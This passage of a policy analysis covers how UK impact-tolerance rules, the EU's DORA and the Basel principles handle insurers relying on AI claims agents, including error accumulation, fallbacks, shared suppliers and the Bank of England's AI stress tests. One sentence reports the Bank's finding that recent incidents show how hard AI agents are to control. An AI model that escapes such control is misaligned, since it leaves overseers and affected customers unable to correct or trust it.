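The definition of intolerable harm could also exclude many wrong decisions. One of the FCA's examples is a firm being unable to restore a client's correct financial position. An insurer that underpays thousands of customers by £50 each could argue that it can find and repay them all. It would still have broken separate rules that require UK insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly.

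Measuring tolerance in time can also hide errors that accumulate while the service keeps running. If the insurer's agents wrongly reject 2 percent of claims, or 20 a day, they will have wrongly rejected 2,000 after 100 days. A two-day outage with no fallback would delay the same number. Because nothing has stopped, the insurer may not realize for months that it has exceeded the equivalent of its two-day tolerance.

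Firms may add other measures to the time limit, so the insurer could set a separate limit for wrong decisions. Suppose it wants to catch a rise in the error rate from 1 to 3 percent within five working days. If reviewers checked 1,000 claims in that time and recognized every error, an alarm set at 20 errors would catch the rise about 98 percent of the time. At half an hour per claim, this would take more than 13 full-time reviewers, which is expensive. But if the reviewers decided each claim before seeing the agents' answer, they would also stay in practice for an outage.

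Discovering a serious error can also cause an outage. If the insurer has to stop its agents because it no longer trusts them, it needs its fallback the same day. A second system that uses the same faulty records or instructions won't help.

### Tolerances that firms set for themselves

A firm can make the rules easier to meet by choosing a generous tolerance. Here is how the same claims office, with all 20 employees present, would do in a ten-day outage under three different tolerances:

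| Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|
| No urgent claim waits more than two days | Met, because staff can decide all 100 urgent claims each day |
| No claim waits more than five days | Exceeded, because some claims wait seven days even if staff always take the oldest first |
| From the third day, staff decide at least half the normal number of claims | Exceeded, because this would take 34 people |

The insurer's staff and preparations are the same in each case. Readers therefore learn little from a report that the insurer stayed within its tolerance unless they know what the tolerance was.

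Some firms asked the regulators to publish benchmarks. The FCA declined, saying firms know best which disruptions would harm their clients. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience*, a paper the regulators issued together, adds that firms may need different tolerances for similar services because their clients differ. For example, an insurer with many elderly customers might need to restore its telephone line sooner than one whose customers all use an app.

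This is a good reason for some variation, but a firm can still choose a tolerance it already knows it can meet. The main protection is that firms must justify their tolerances in writing, and supervisors can challenge them. The FCA also argues that requiring every firm to include a length of time in its tolerances makes them easier to compare.

Industry groups can provide some consistency. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025) helps insurers grade the harm from a disruption. On its scale, an inconvenience is a short-term problem that causes no financial loss.

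Regulators can also set a common tolerance. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has its own tolerance for payments and settlement, which it updated after a 2022 test, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. A similar tolerance for urgent insurance claims would make insurers' results easier to compare.

The rules are also weak on repeated outages, because the FCA tells firms to set each tolerance for a single disruption rather than for several added together. An insurer with a two-day tolerance could have ten outages of a day and a half in one year, 15 days in all, without exceeding it. But it would have to review each disruption and correct the weaknesses it found.

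### What firms said about the cost

Most of the 32 respondents who commented on the FCA's cost estimates agreed with them, but several said some of the figures were too low. Some firms worried that the costs would fall hardest on small companies, and one warned that the costs could raise prices and keep new competitors out. One respondent to the testing rules feared that suppliers might get so many test requests that they would refuse them or start charging.

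The FCA had based its estimates on replies from 146 of the 1,562 firms it surveyed. It left out one firm's estimate because the figure was about ten times as high as those of similar firms. That may have been sensible, but a firm could also report an unusually high figure because it had discovered how much work its fallback needs. The FCA kept its estimates and made the rules somewhat cheaper to follow. For example, instead of requiring yearly scenario tests, as it had proposed, it required them "on a regular basis" and after important changes.

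A supplier replacing its AI model could be one of those important changes. If the supplier does this every few months, an insurer that tests only once a year may be relying on results for a model it no longer uses.

### The EU and Basel rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers only risks from information and communication technology, whereas the UK rules cover any disruption to an important service, including one that begins when key employees fall ill.

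DORA is more specific about precautions. Firms must report major technology incidents, include certain terms in suppliers' contracts and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical or important function. All but the smallest must keep spare technical capacity and test their continuity plans at least once a year. An EU insurer with one AI supplier would therefore need a plan for leaving it, but that plan could be to switch to another AI system.

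DORA is also clearer than the UK rules about functions that keep running but produce wrong results. It counts a function as critical or important if "defective" performance would seriously impair the firm's compliance with financial law. This can cover claims decisions, though DORA doesn't set a limit on how many can be wrong.

The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, published its *Principles for Operational Resilience* in 2021. Like the UK rules, the principles involve mapping and testing with severe but plausible scenarios, but they apply only to banks and have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. They define tolerance by the disruption a bank is willing to accept, while the FCA's definition is based on harm to clients and the financial system. Protiviti's *U.K. Supervisory Authorities, Basel Committee Refine Resilience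 Expectations* (2022) describes the principles as a refinement of the committee's earlier positions.

### Oversight of shared suppliers

An insurer has little power to inspect a large cloud company, and hundreds of insurers asking the same questions would duplicate work. The UK and the EU have therefore given regulators powers over critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once.

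In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers for direct oversight, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The UK has moved more slowly. Its rules for critical third parties took effect in January 2025 but apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee criticized the Treasury in April for not committing to include major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. In July the Bank of England was still stressing the importance of putting the regime into operation.

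Oversight could make a shared supplier less likely to fail and help it recover faster. An insurer would still have to work out how to decide claims until the supplier recovered, and it would remain responsible for its own impact tolerance. A specialist supplier of claims agents may also be too small to qualify for oversight. The Bank is considering what to expect of important suppliers below the threshold.

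### AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused UK regulators of a "wait and see" approach to AI. It called for stress tests of market shocks that automated systems might cause, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis* reported that more than three quarters of UK financial firms were using AI, some to process insurance claims.

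The Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, rejected the accusation and described the Bank as proactive in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Later in April, Insurance Journal reported that the Bank would test whether AI systems could worsen a market fall by all selling at once.

By July the Bank of England was more worried about cyberattacks. AI can find weaknesses in software quickly, so firms have to repair their systems faster and more often. The Bank expects this to cause more errors and a higher risk of outages, even if attackers never gain an advantage. Firms may also come to depend on a few AI companies for their defences. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups.

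The Bank's 2027 operational stress test will include a scenario involving the most advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank also scheduled a December 2026 exercise in which financial authorities will practise responding to several AI-related incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 percent of firms expected AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

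These plans focus on attacks and market-wide disruption. An insurer that depends on AI agents also needs a simpler test, in which it switches the agents off and counts how many claims it can still decide. The closest official equivalent is the Bank's 2026 test, which examines the failure of a cloud provider. The Bank will publish the results in summer 2027.

Other regulators have focused on how firms use AI in normal conditions. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervision of firms. In an August 2025 opinion, the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, called for human oversight throughout an AI system's life. An insurer could perhaps meet that expectation with reviewers who never decide a claim themselves.

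### Whether outages have become shorter or rarer

No published study appears to show that the UK rules have made outages shorter or rarer. The FCA said in 2021 that it expected the number and type of reported incidents to improve in the longer term. Such a change would still be hard to interpret, because firms that monitor their services more closely may report more incidents even if they have fewer.

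In early 2025 the Treasury Committee collected figures from nine large banks and building societies, which had suffered at least 803 hours of unplanned outages since January 2023. All of these outages came before the deadline for staying within tolerances, so the figures could serve as a rough baseline for a later survey.

During the coronavirus pandemic, the FCA found that firms that had already mapped their important services were in a much stronger position. They could identify key workers and arrange home working more quickly. However, firms that mapped their services before they had to may simply have been better managed.

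The Bank of England's stress tests have mainly revealed weaknesses. In 2022 it asked firms to model a disruption that damaged the data in a retail payment system. One lesson was that firms should look for another way to make the payment and also plan to reduce the harm to customers, for instance by giving them credit. A 2024 test of wholesale services, which financial firms provide to each other, found that firms needed to better understand their role in keeping the financial system stable. The Bank says participation is voluntary, and the tests don't show how quickly the same firms recover from real outages.

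In 2022 the FCA and PRA fined the bank TSB a total of £48.65 million for poorly managing the risks of a move to a new computer platform, including those from the company that ran it. TSB had moved its customers to the platform in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed, and every branch had problems. TSB did not return to normal until that December. It had paid customers £32.7 million in compensation before the fine.

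Regulators based the fines on older, more general rules because impact tolerances did not exist in 2018. The fines may encourage other banks to prepare better, but they can't show whether tolerances work. The failure also shows that a branch network may be a poor fallback for a website, because counter staff can't do much for customers if they need the same computer system as the website.

Some kinds of financial firm have to follow the rules only above a certain size. A better test would compare outages at firms just above and just below that size, before and after March 2025. Both groups would have to record outages in the same way, including how long each one lasted and how much work the firm completed during it.
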